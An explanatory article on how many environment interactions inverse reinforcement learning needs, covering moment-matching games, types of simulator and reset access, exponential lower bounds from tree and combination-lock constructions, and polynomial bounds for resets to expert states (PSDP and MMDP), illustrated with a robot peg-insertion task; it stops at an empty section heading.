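# How Many Environment Interactions Inverse Reinforcement Learning Needs, and What Resets and Simulators Change

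## Inverse reinforcement learning and how its interactions are counted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that learn how to act from examples of expert behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each moment, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high total score. An IRL algorithm instead starts from recordings of the expert, guesses reward functions under which the expert scores well, and searches for behaviour that scores about as well under them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, observe that economists and cognitive scientists often want the recovered reward for its own sake, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to imitate the expert or predict what the expert will do. Ren, Swamy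 and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite autonomous driving and Google Maps among the uses of IRL.

Each attempt the learner makes during the search takes time and can break things on a physical robot, or uses computing power in a simulator. For some tasks, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the task's length, which makes the method impractical for all but short ones. Whether this happens depends largely on where the learner is allowed to start its attempts and what behaviour it can produce.

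### The peg task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a task such as putting a peg in a hole with a robot arm. A *state* records everything relevant about the present moment, such as the arm's joint angles, the peg's position and whether the peg touches the rim. An *action* is one motor command. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (hence "Markov"). A reward function r assigns a number to each state and action, for instance 1 for every time step the peg sits in the hole and 0 otherwise. The horizon H is the number of time steps in one attempt, or *episode*. If the arm takes twenty commands a second and an attempt lasts ten seconds, H is 200.

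A *policy*, written π, is a rule for acting. It maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In practice it is usually a neural network, and the policy class Π is the set of policies the learner can output, say every setting of that network's weights. The *value* of a policy under a reward function f is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over chance:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(s_H, a_H) ]

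A *demonstration* is one recorded episode of the expert, who might be a technician steering the arm by remote control. It contains states and actions but no rewards. The learner has to make the imitation gap, J(expert, r) − J(π, r), small for the true reward r without seeing r.

### Matching the expert under every candidate reward

Since the learner does not know r, it prepares for every candidate at once. Call the set of candidates the reward class F, and assume that r is somewhere in it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, organised much of imitation learning around a two-player game, and later work on interaction costs has largely kept it:

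min over π in Π, max over f in F, of J(expert, f) − J(π, f)

One player chooses a policy to try to make the performance gap between the expert and the learner small, while the other chooses a reward function to try to make that gap as large as possible.

This game is useful because the true reward is one of the candidates, so the gap under it cannot exceed the largest gap over all candidates. A policy that keeps the largest gap below some number also keeps the true gap below that number, whichever candidate is the true reward.

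Suppose the candidate rewards for the peg task are weighted sums of two counts, the time steps with the peg seated and the time steps with the arm pressing too hard, with each weight between −1 and 1. The expert averages 50 seated steps and 2 hard-pressing steps per episode, and the learner averages 46 and 5. The reward player's best choice is weight 1 on seating and −1 on pressing, which gives the expert 48 points and the learner 41, a gap of 7. If the true reward counts only seated steps, the real gap is 4. The learner can shrink this gap without identifying the true reward, by bringing both of its averages near the expert's. Researchers call this procedure *moment matching* because each of these averages is a moment.

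This protection covers only the rewards in the reward class. If the factory also cares about scratches on the table and no candidate reward accounts for them, the learner can match the expert perfectly in the game and still ruin the table. Enlarging the class to include such a reward fixes this, but the learner may then need more demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) proves guarantees for its own algorithm in which the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the size of the reward class.

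Swamy and colleagues also showed in 2021 how the guarantee scales with the task's length, H. If the learner solves the game to within ε per time step, the total gap between learner and expert is at most a constant times εH. Methods that only match the expert's actions on the expert's own states can have a gap that grows as εH², because an early mistake may take the learner to states no demonstration covers. Avoiding this quadratic growth is a major reason to let the learner interact with the environment.

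### The reward step and the policy search

Algorithms solve the game by alternating between two steps. In the outer step, the algorithm compares the demonstrations with episodes from the current policy and picks a reward that scores the expert higher than the policy. In the inner step, the policy search, it runs reinforcement learning on that reward. Early in training, the arm might wave the peg well away from the hole, and the algorithm would then reward closeness to the hole. Once the arm hovers over the hole, closeness no longer distinguishes it from the expert, so the algorithm rewards depth of insertion instead.

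The algorithms differ in which player follows a *no-regret* rule, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Without such a rule, the two players could cycle, with the reward switching between closeness and depth while the policy gets worse at one as it learns the other. In a *dual* algorithm, the reward player follows the rule. Each new reward takes account of all the policies so far, and the policy search then looks for the best policy under that reward alone. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method from 2008, works this way. In a *primal* algorithm, the policy player follows the rule. It improves against the average of all rewards so far, while the reward player picks whatever reward best separates the expert from the current policy. GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), is primal, though in practice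 it takes only a small policy improvement step each time.

Ren and colleagues give a short proof that the alternation works. Run N rounds, with rewards f₁ to f_N and policies π₁ to π_N, and output the mixture that picks one of the N policies at random for each episode. The mixture's gap under the true reward is the average of the N policies' gaps under it. That average cannot exceed the average gap under the worst single reward in the class. And because the reward player has low regret, the rewards it actually chose were nearly as damaging as that worst one. Putting the steps together:

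J(expert, r) − J(mixture, r) ≤ (policy shortfall)/N + H × (reward regret)/N

The policy shortfall is the sum, over all rounds, of how far each πᵢ fell short of the expert under that round's reward fᵢ. The reward regret is measured per time step, which is why its term has a factor of H. That term goes to zero as N grows.

The inequality requires πᵢ only to match the expert on average under fᵢ, not to be the best policy under fᵢ. Standard IRL algorithms search for the best policy anyway, which can take exponentially many interactions. Starting the learner from states in the demonstrations is one way to take advantage of the weaker requirement. Ren and colleagues argue that even primal algorithms that take small steps still end up solving a potentially hard exploration problem at least once.

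The reward step needs few environment interactions, because the demonstrations already provide an estimate of J(expert, f) and a modest batch of episodes provides one of J(π, f). Nearly all the trial and error happens during the policy search.

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

"Sample-efficient" is an unhelpful phrase in this field because "sample" can mean at least two things, including expert demonstrations and environment interactions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that its method, GAIL, needs little expert data but is not particularly efficient in environment interaction. GAIL needed about as many interactions as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

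A learner can sometimes use more interaction to reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Li and colleagues tabulate known bounds on both. For small environments with a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning, which is plain supervised learning of the expert's actions, needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H and no interaction. The MB-TAIL algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional only to the square root of H, but its number of interactions is proportional to H times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. At H = 200, MB-TAIL needs about 14 times fewer demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the technician's time or the robot's time is scarcer.

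*Expert queries* require the expert to be available during training, to say what to do in a state the learner has reached, whereas a demonstration is a recording that needs nothing further from the expert. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, relies on such queries. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) studies a milder version in which the expert takes over for a single step and the learner sees only where that step leads. According to the paper, this still assumes much stronger access to the expert than recordings do. For the peg task, a technician would have to be on call for the whole training run, ready to take the controls from an awkward position. IRL in its usual form makes no expert queries.

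The remaining resource is *computation*. Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) points out that each step sampled from a simulator takes computing time, so the number of interactions is a lower bound on the total computation of a simulation-based method. It is not an upper bound, because an algorithm can need few interactions and still require too much computation to be practical. For example, *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that its SimGolf algorithm needs few episodes but describes it as computationally inefficient.

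### Polynomial growth, and steps against episodes

Theorems in this area mostly classify algorithms by how the number of interactions they need grows with the horizon H. Growth is *polynomial* in the horizon if the number is at most a fixed power of H, such as H³, times factors that do not involve H. It is *exponential* if H appears in the exponent, as in 2^H for a task with two actions per step. Raising H from 20 to 200 increases H³ from 8,000 to 8 million, and 2^H from about a million to roughly 10⁶⁰.

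A polynomial number of samples can still take a long time to collect, and how long depends heavily on whether a sample is a time step or an episode. Eight million time steps on the peg robot, at twenty a second, take under five days, while eight million episodes of ten seconds each take two and a half years. Papers use both units. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, count a sample as one episode, possibly a partial one, and remark that other common counts agree up to a factor of H. Mhammedi and colleagues also count episodes, whereas Kakade counts single calls to whatever supplies the samples. A factor of H can never turn an exponential bound into a polynomial one, so the choice of unit doesn't affect whether a method is feasible in principle, but it does matter when comparing two polynomial bounds.

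The scale of the reward causes a similar problem. Some papers allow a reward of up to 1 at each time step, so an episode's total can reach H, while others cap the total at 1. An error of ε on the capped scale is an error of εH on the other. Li and colleagues convert everything to the capped scale, which changes the interaction bound for one algorithm, BRIG, from the fourth power of H to the second, even though the algorithm is the same. Exponents from different papers therefore can't be compared without first checking the reward scale.

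### What the learner may do to the environment

The number of interactions a task needs also depends on how the agent is allowed to interact with the environment. In the most restrictive setting in Kakade's thesis, the agent gets a single unbroken stream of experience with no resets. In IRL research, the agent can nearly always at least start a new episode.

| Access | What the learner may do | In the peg task |
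|---|---|---|
| Start-state access | Begin episodes only from the task's ordinary starting states | The arm starts every attempt from its home pose |
| Local simulator | Also return to any state it has already visited | The learner reloads a snapshot from one of its own earlier attempts |
| Reset distribution | Also begin from a state drawn at random from a fixed collection | An attempt starts with the peg already halfway in |
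| Generative model | Name any state and action and receive a sampled next state | "Peg two millimetres left of the hole, push down": the simulator returns what happens |

Most physical robots allow only start-state access, the weakest of the four types of access. Any of the other three can reproduce it, provided the learner can still draw an ordinary starting state. A generative model can also reproduce a local simulator. To continue from a remembered state, the learner gives the model that state and the action its policy picks, receives the next state, and repeats the process from there. This takes up to H calls per episode.

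The reset distribution is hard to place in the ranking. It gives the learner less control than a generative model because the learner cannot pick the state it lands in, and Kakade calls it considerably weaker for that reason. But it also carries information about which states are worth visiting, which a generative model does not. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial task in which each good situation can appear to the learner as any of 2^H different observations and each bad one as any of 2^(2H). The learner may query any observation, but it does not know which are good, and a guess hits a good one about once in 2^H tries. They prove that no reasonable number of queries lets the learner build a useful reset distribution. The peg arm would face a similar problem if it could query any camera image without knowing which images show a peg near a hole.

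So a generative model can replace a reset distribution only if the learner is also given states drawn from that distribution. In IRL, the demonstrations provide states that a competent policy visits. A local simulator and a reset distribution also cannot replace each other in general, because the local simulator can return the learner only to states it has already reached on its own, while the reset distribution may start it in a valuable state but will not, in a large state space, return it to the same state twice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues define *hybrid resets* as access to both.

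In reinforcement learning theory, a "generative model" is the kind of access in the last row of the table. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) describes it as an oracle that returns a sample of the next state for any state-action pair. The term is unrelated here to systems that generate text or images. Applied authors use it more loosely. When Ren and colleagues write that an earlier method requires generative model access, they mean that the method has to place the learner in arbitrary states. Taken literally, this is equivalent to the theorists' definition, since a learner that can enter any state and then take any action can sample the next state for any state-action pair. But the earlier method needs much less than that. It only starts from states in the demonstrations, which is a reset distribution, so a theorem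 that relies on arbitrary queries does not automatically apply to it.

Even that weaker requirement can be hard to meet outside a simulator. A simulator can load a state from a file, such as a peg halfway in and slightly tilted, but on a workbench someone has to set it up by hand, at the right angle and with the right contact forces, thousands of times. Swamy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it was unclear how to perform such resets in the real world.

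### What the learner is able to represent

The remaining conditions concern the policy class. An expert is *realisable* if its policy lies in the class. In the peg task, this holds if the demonstrations come from a trained network and the learner uses the same kind of network with the same sensors. The learner can then, in principle, copy the expert exactly, so the game has a solution with a gap of zero under every reward.

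*Misspecification* means that the expert's policy lies outside the class. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give an example close to the running one: a manipulator moves a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it as deftly as a person because it lacks a sense of touch. Neither more demonstrations nor more computation solves this problem. They consider misspecification common in practice. They add that even demonstrations recorded by steering a robot of the same make and model may not be realisable, because wear and manufacturing tolerances make each arm slightly different. Under misspecification, the best achievable gap may be above zero.

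In general reinforcement learning theory, including the work of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, "realisability" means that the policy class contains the *optimal* policy for the task. But in IRL it means that the class contains the *expert's* policy, which may be far from optimal.

*Policy completeness* is more demanding and less intuitive. A policy class is complete if, for every policy π in it, it also contains the greedy improvement of π. This is the policy that, in each state, takes the action that would lead to the highest total reward if the learner followed π for the rest of the episode. Suppose the arm's policy class contains only policies that move at one constant speed. The greedy improvement of a medium-speed policy may well move fast while the peg is far from the hole and slow down near the rim. No constant-speed policy does that, so the class would not be complete. A class is always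 complete if its policies cover every possible combination of actions across states.

Completeness guarantees that the class contains an optimal policy, but it is not directly a condition on the expert, and a class can easily contain the expert without being complete. Completeness also depends on the reward function, because it is defined in terms of the highest total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single reward function, so the class only has to be complete for that one. In IRL the reward changes from round to round, and a class that is complete when the reward is based on closeness to the hole may not be complete when it is based on gentle contact.

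## Proofs that interaction can grow exponentially with the horizon

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

In one task, a learner makes H choices in a row, each among A actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state. The states form a tree. The learner starts at the root, each action leads down one branch, and after H steps the learner reaches one of A^H leaves. One leaf has a reward of 1, and every other state has a reward of 0. Nothing in the task is random, so a deterministic policy follows one path from the root to a leaf.

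A learner that doesn't know which path leads to the reward can only try them. An episode that ends at an empty leaf rules out that leaf and gives no hint about the others, not even whether the first action was right. After n episodes at n different leaves, the chance of having found the reward is n/A^H, so an even chance takes half of all the leaves. With two actions per step, and a robot that takes twenty commands a second, the numbers are:

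| Horizon H | Paths | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Under 9 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 12 days |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 89 million years |

The problem is hard because the reward arrives only at the end. If each correct turn earned a point, the learner could find the path one action at a time, in at most A × H episodes. With two actions and H = 20, that is 40 episodes instead of about a million.

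Kakade's 2003 thesis used a tree of this kind for ordinary reinforcement learning, and Swamy and colleagues extended it to IRL in 2023. In their version, the expert always takes the left-most action, the policy class contains all A^H paths, and the reward class contains A^H rewards, one for each leaf. The expert is therefore realisable and the true reward is among the candidates. They prove that the standard primal and dual algorithms still need on the order of A^H interactions to return a policy whose value falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum value. Every path earns 0 or 1, so only the expert's own path meets this threshold.

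The proof treats dual and primal algorithms separately. In a dual algorithm, each round's policy search uses a new reward that is given at only one leaf, and it has to go through the tree to find that leaf. In a primal algorithm, the search maximises the average of all the rewards so far, so several leaves may carry some reward. The learner still can't stop at the first one it finds, because another leaf may have a higher average if the reward step has chosen it more often.

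The learner has to search for reward even though its own algorithm picked the reward function. The function only scores states and actions, and the learner doesn't know which actions lead to which states. In the peg task, the learner can know that a seated peg earns a point without knowing which 200 motor commands will seat it.

The theorem covers only algorithms whose policy search ignores the demonstrations, so it is not a lower bound on imitation in general. In the same tree, a single demonstration records the expert's action in every state along the left-most path, and behavioural cloning copies those actions and reaches the rewarded leaf with no interaction. The theorem shows that the usual IRL recipe can make an easy problem very hard, because it uses the demonstrations to choose rewards but ignores them during the policy search.

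### Rewards that move between leaves

IRL runs its policy search many times, and an exponential search in one round does not necessarily reduce the number of interactions the next round needs. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a four-leaf binary tree in which the expert always goes to leaf 1. Every candidate reward gives one point to leaf 1 and a bonus to one of the other three leaves. Ren and colleagues set the bonus to one point as well, so the expert is tied for best. With a bonus of two points, the expert is not optimal under any of the candidates.

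Suppose the first reward has its bonus on leaf 2. The policy search eventually finds that leaf and collects 2 points, while the expert collects 1. The reward step must now score the expert above the learner, so it moves the bonus to leaf 3, which the learner's current policy never visits. The expert gets 1 point and the learner gets 0. The search starts again and finds leaf 3, and the bonus moves to leaf 4. In each round, the learner searches the tree and ends up at a leaf the expert never visits. This is harmless with four leaves, but at depth 20 each search could take a million episodes. The policy also changes completely from round to round, which Ren and colleagues identify as a source of instability in training.

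This searching was unnecessary because a learner that went to leaf 1 in every round would have matched the expert under every reward, which is all the convergence proof requires.

A primal algorithm handles the moving bonus somewhat better because it averages the rewards. Over the three rounds, leaf 1 averages 1 point and each of the others averages two thirds of a point, so the expert's path comes out best. But the learner has to find the rewarded leaves before it can compare them, so it again has to explore the tree. Ren and colleagues add that extensive exploration can be necessary even if the reward step always picks the true reward, because the algorithm still computes the optimal policy for that reward.

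They also looked for the moving reward in practice by tracking the gap between expert and learner, as scored by the current reward, over the first 100,000 interactions of a primal algorithm. The reward step repeatedly exposed new differences, which widened the gap again while the policy was still improving on earlier rewards. This supports the mechanism but does not test exponential growth, which would require comparing runs at different horizons.

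*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the learner competing against all policies, when it only needs to compete against those that visit similar states to the expert. Wu and colleagues point out that the search might not stop even if the demonstrations are added to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that many reinforcement learning algorithms train on. Even if the reward is high along the left-most path and low everywhere else, a standard algorithm may still try the other paths to learn that they are worth little.

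### Why bounds in the number of states do not remove the problem

Reinforcement learning theory has long had algorithms that need a number of episodes polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. These guarantees are consistent with the tree result because the tree has exponentially many states. A binary tree of depth H has 2^(H+1) − 1 states, or over two million at H = 20, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the horizon for this tree. The generative-model bounds in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) are also polynomial in the number of states, so they too grow exponentially with the horizon here.

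Robotics has a similar problem for a different reason. If an arm has seven joints and each joint angle is rounded to one of 100 values, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, before counting the position of the peg. With camera images as input, there are far more.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, give a general version of the lower bound, which they credit to a 2016 paper. For some policy classes, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy in the class is at least on the order of

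min{ A^H, |Π|, S × A } / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and S is the number of states. This holds even with a generative model. Three simple methods come close to matching it, one for each term:

- *Try every policy.* Run each policy for about 1/ε² episodes and keep the one with the highest average. The cost grows with |Π|.
- *Learn state by state.* Use a standard algorithm for small environments, which keeps separate estimates for each state and action. The cost grows with S × A.
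- *Act at random.* Choose every action by chance, then estimate each policy's value from the episodes that happen to agree with it at every step. Only about one episode in A^H agrees with a given policy, so the cost grows with A^H.

In the tree, all three terms are exponential in the horizon. If the task is short, the policy class is small, or there are few states, the corresponding term is small and the method that depends on it is practical.

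The problem can be easy even when all three terms are large. Jia and colleagues give an example with two actions, 0 and 1, in which each policy takes action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 everywhere else. With enough states, the smallest of the three terms is 2^H, yet about H³/ε² episodes are enough. Each of these policies takes action 1 at most once per episode, so there are few different action sequences to learn about.

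They turn this observation into a measure called *spanning capacity*, the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in a class can collectively reach at a single time step in any deterministic environment. It is A^H for the class of all paths through the tree and H + 1 for the class in the example. With a generative model, the worst-case number of samples is proportional to the spanning capacity, up to factors of H and the logarithm of the size of the class. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the spanning capacity is exponentially large for many classes of interest, including linear policies.

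### A combination lock with rich observations

The tree is hard partly because it contains so many different situations. It has A^H leaves, so any reset distribution must give some leaf a probability of at most 1/A^H and cannot cover them all well. In 2025 Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that policy search can fail even when the task has only a few underlying situations and the learner has a good simulator.

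The construction builds on a standard example called the combination lock. The learner stays in a good situation as long as it follows a secret sequence of H actions, the code. One wrong action moves it to a bad situation for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 point for taking the correct last action while still in the good situation.

This lock is easy if the learner can recognise the states it has visited. The lock has two states per time step and two actions per state, so at H = 20 the learner has at most 80 state-action pairs to try, compared with about a million possible codes. An algorithm that tries untested actions whenever it returns to a familiar state will open the lock in a polynomial number of episodes.

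*Rich observations* take away this advantage. The learner now sees only an observation drawn at random from a very large set, instead of the situation itself, much as two camera images of a well-aligned peg will never agree in every pixel. At H = 20, there are about 1.1 trillion possible observations at each step after the first. The learner almost never sees the same one twice, so it has no familiar states to return to, and it can't tell from an observation whether it has already made a mistake. Its only feedback is the final reward, which it gets only if all H actions were right. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) used an earlier lock of this type to prove an exponential lower bound for learners with start-state access.

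If good and bad observations were equally common, a learner with a generative model could find the lock's code with a few queries per digit. It could try both actions from random observations at the last time step, about half of which would be good, and the rewards would reveal the last digit. The learner could then go back one step, try each action followed by the digit already found, and work backwards to the start in the same way.

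This is why Krishnamurthy and colleagues make good observations rare. At each step, only 2^H of the 2^(2H) observations are good, so at H = 20 a random query has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. From a bad observation, the learner gets no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing about the code from the query.

The other conditions favour the learner. The policy class consists of all 2^H fixed action sequences, so it includes the code. It is also policy-complete, because taking the correct digit is a greedy choice in every state. In the good situation, it is never worse than the alternatives, and in the bad situation, no action matters. A good reset distribution also exists, since picking good and bad observations with equal probability would give every state at least half the probability that any policy gives it. But the learner can't access or construct this distribution.

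The theorem applies to algorithms that make no random choices of their own and return a policy from the class. Any such algorithm needs 2^Ω(H) samples (2 raised to at least some constant times H) to guarantee a policy within 1/8 of the best.

The proof compares locks whose last digit is 0 with locks whose last digit is 1. Suppose the learner makes T rounds of queries, with one query per time step in each round. Unless T is exponentially large, it is very likely that every new observation the learner names after the first step is bad and that every observation it receives is one it has not seen before. The transitions then look almost like random noise, and a failed attempt from the start rules out little more than the one sequence the learner tried. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the data from the two groups of locks differ by at most T⁴H/2^(H−9) in total variation, a distance that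 runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. While this bound is small, the learner can do little better than guess the last digit.

At H = 200, this formula rules out success within about 5 × 10¹³ rounds. At H = 20, it rules out success only within two rounds, so the theorem gives almost no information about short tasks. The theorem proves exponential growth, but the formula is probably a poor estimate of how many samples a given lock takes.

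The result is also specific to learners that know only a policy class. Mhammedi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a local simulator is enough for polynomial learning if the learner has a suitable class of *value functions*, which predict the future reward from each state and action, and the class contains the optimal one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain why this does not conflict with their theorem. A value function for the lock has to distinguish good observations from bad ones, and there are so many ways to divide up the observations that even the logarithm of the number of candidate functions is exponential in H. A learner with a small class of candidates would already know a lot about which observations are good.

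For policy search, even a simulator that can answer any query is of little use without demonstrations or some other guide to which states to query. In the 20-step lock, one successful demonstration contains 19 good observations from after the first step, each of which would take about a million random queries to find. An expert who answers questions can also help. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the number of samples becomes polynomial in A, H and the logarithm of the number of policies if the expert is realisable and the learner can ask how valuable each action is to the expert.

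Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, proves that exponential lower bounds can still hold even when the learner's reset distribution covers every reachable state reasonably well. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues warn that expert states may be of little use if none of the learner's policies can reach them.

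## Proofs that resets to expert states make interaction polynomial

One demonstration in the 20-step tree includes the 20 states where the expert chose an action. A learner that can start rollouts from those states doesn't have to find the rewarded leaf by luck. It can start one step above the leaf, learn the last action, and then work back to the root, learning one action at a time. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) turned this idea into a general reinforcement learning algorithm, PSDP. The polynomial guarantees for IRL come from extending PSDP to rewards that change during training.

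### Learning the last action first

PSDP takes a reward function, a policy class Π and a *base distribution* for every time step. The base distribution for step t is a collection of states that indicates roughly where a good policy tends to be at that moment. The output is a sequence of H policies, one per time step:

1. For the last step, H, draw states from the base distribution and choose the policy in Π that earns the most reward on average with a single action. Call it π_H.
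2. For step H − 1, draw states from that step's distribution and choose the policy that earns the most over two steps, given that π_H takes the second.
3. Continue backwards to step 1, always leaving the later policies as they are.

In the peg task, the algorithm starts with the peg already seated and learns which command keeps it there. Later in training, it places the arm at the rim with the peg slightly tilted, tries a command, and uses the policies it has already learned to finish the insertion. The arm never has to get from its home pose to the hole by chance.

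In the tree, two rollouts from each of the 20 expert states, one per action, are enough. That is 40 rollouts and 420 time steps, compared with about a million episodes for a search from the root. If the current reward is on a leaf away from the expert's path, the 40 rollouts may miss it, but the expert doesn't collect that reward either. Behavioural cloning solves the tree with no rollouts, but it needs the expert's actions, while PSDP needs only the expert's states.

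With two actions, each step of PSDP becomes a weighted classification problem. The learner draws a state, estimates from rollouts what each action would earn there, and labels the state with the better action. The example's weight is the difference between the two estimates, so a state where the better action earns 10 points more counts ten times as much as one where it earns 1 point more. Any standard classifier can then fit a policy to the labels.

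The classification can be computationally hard. Bagnell and colleagues consider policies that separate the states with a linear boundary. Linear programming efficiently finds a boundary that gets every label right, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the best boundary is NP-hard, so the learner has to use an approximation.

Finding the best policy, even approximately, is NP-hard when an agent sees only part of the state and has no memory. But if PSDP's base distribution gives it the states that the best sequence of such policies would visit, it finds an optimal sequence in time polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and observations.

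### The gap as a sum over expert states

The guarantee for PSDP uses the *performance difference lemma*. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the lemma for discounted tasks with no fixed horizon. Bagnell and colleagues' proof contains the fixed-horizon version.

Let Q_t(s, a) be the total reward from step t onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its own policies π_{t+1}, …, π_H. The lemma is:

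J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) = Σ over t = 1, …, H of E[ Q_t(s_t, expert's action) − Q_t(s_t, π_t's action) ]

Here s_t is a random state that the expert visits at step t. Each term is the average advantage of the expert's action over the learner's in that state, when the learner chooses all later actions in both cases.

To see why this holds, suppose a technician steers the arm for the first t steps and then hands over to the learner. Let G_t be the average total reward of such an episode. G_0 is the learner's own score and G_H is the expert's, so the gap between them is the sum of the differences G_t − G_{t−1} for t from 1 to H. The episodes used to compute G_{t−1} and G_t differ only in who acts at step t. In both, the technician acts at every earlier step and the learner at every later one, so G_t − G_{t−1} is the t-th term of the lemma.

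Suppose a three-step task has G_0 = 0.5, G_1 = 0.6, G_2 = 0.9 and G_3 = 1. The gap of 0.5 splits into 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so most of the loss comes from the learner's second action.

Kakade and Langford used the lemma to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning can get stuck. An ordinary learner looks for improvements in the states it visits, but the lemma averages over the states the better policy visits. In the tree, if a learner is heading to an empty leaf, changing any one of its actions will usually still earn it nothing. It therefore finds no room for improvement in its own data, even though the expert earns a full point more.

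### Why the expert's own states are enough

Now let PSDP use the expert's states as its base distribution. At step t it looks for the policy in Π with the highest average Q_t, and it takes that average over the same states as the t-th term of the lemma. If the expert is realisable, the expert's policy is one of the candidates, and the best candidate must do at least as well. A search that comes within Hε of the best candidate therefore keeps the t-th term at or below Hε. (The factor of H is there because ε measures error per time step, while Q_t is a total that can reach H.) With H such terms:

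J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ H × Hε = εH²

This argument uses only averages, so the learner may choose worse actions than the expert in some states as long as it makes up for them in others. The argument also doesn't require converting an average over one set of states into an average over another, because the resets and the lemma use the same distribution over states.

Bagnell and colleagues' theorem covers any base distribution, but its guarantee includes a penalty. In terms of total reward, the penalty is H² times the average distance between the base distribution and the distribution of states visited by the policy that PSDP competes with. That distance is zero here. For resets that only cover good states, the standard guarantee in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper requires policy completeness, and Li proves that it is not enough for the policy class to contain the optimal policy.

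### MMDP plays a game at every time step

PSDP needs a known reward, which an imitator doesn't have. Swamy and colleagues adapted it in 2023 by adding the reward player from the two-player game. Their first algorithm, MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming), does the following for each time step t, starting with the last:

1. Reset the learner to a random state that the expert visited at step t.
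2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for later steps until the episode ends.
3. Repeat this M times and store the rollouts.
4. Choose π_t to make the largest gap over all rewards in F as small as possible, where the gap compares the expert's action at step t with π_t's action.

The learner's later policies finish the episode in both halves of the comparison, as in the lemma, so the game at step t controls the t-th term. If the true reward is in F, the term under that reward is at most the largest term under any reward in F. The game also has a good solution when the expert is realisable, because copying the expert's action makes the gap zero under every reward.

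The rollouts in step 2 don't depend on the reward, so the algorithm can use one batch for all the candidates. It records states and actions and calculates each candidate's score afterwards. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the rollouts whose random action matches that policy's choice and multiplies their scores by the number of actions, A, to compensate for the discarded ones.

The number of rollouts follows from a standard bound on how far an average of random samples can stray from its true value. The estimates must be accurate for every pair of a policy and a reward, which makes |Π| × |F| pairs. For all of them to be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Swamy and colleagues show that M can be of order log(|Π||F|/δ) × H²A²/ε². Each rollout lasts at most H steps, so the cost of one round is of order

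log(|Π||F|/δ) × H³A²/ε²

interactions. MMDP has H rounds, one per time step, which gives a total of order log(|Π||F|/δ) × H⁴A²/ε². The horizon never appears in an exponent, and neither does the number of states appear anywhere.

Swamy and colleagues give no numerical example, so here is a rough one. The gap is at most εH², so keeping it within a tenth of the maximum reward, or 0.1H, requires ε = 0.1/H. With two actions, a log term of 30 and constant factors ignored, one round then takes 30 × H³ × 4 × 100H² = 12,000H⁵ interactions, and all H rounds take 12,000H⁶.

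| Horizon H | 12,000H⁶ | 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

At H = 20, the polynomial bound is far worse than trying every path. The two are equal at about H = 47, and by H = 100 the polynomial bound is smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

Neither column is a useful forecast of training time. At twenty commands a second, the peg robot would need over a billion years to collect the steps in the last row. The number is this large partly because the bound is loose. In the proof, a rollout's score can range up to H, although ε applies to the score divided by H. Using the smaller range would remove two powers of H and leave 12,000H⁴ steps, which would still take about 30,000 years at H = 200.

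The log term of 30, by contrast, is optimistic. It allows for about 10¹³ combinations of policies and rewards, including the allowance for failure, whereas a neural network with a million 32-bit weights would alone add about 22 million to the log term. For such classes, theorists usually replace the count of policies with a measure of how flexible the class is, as Swamy and colleagues suggest.

### A fall at the first step

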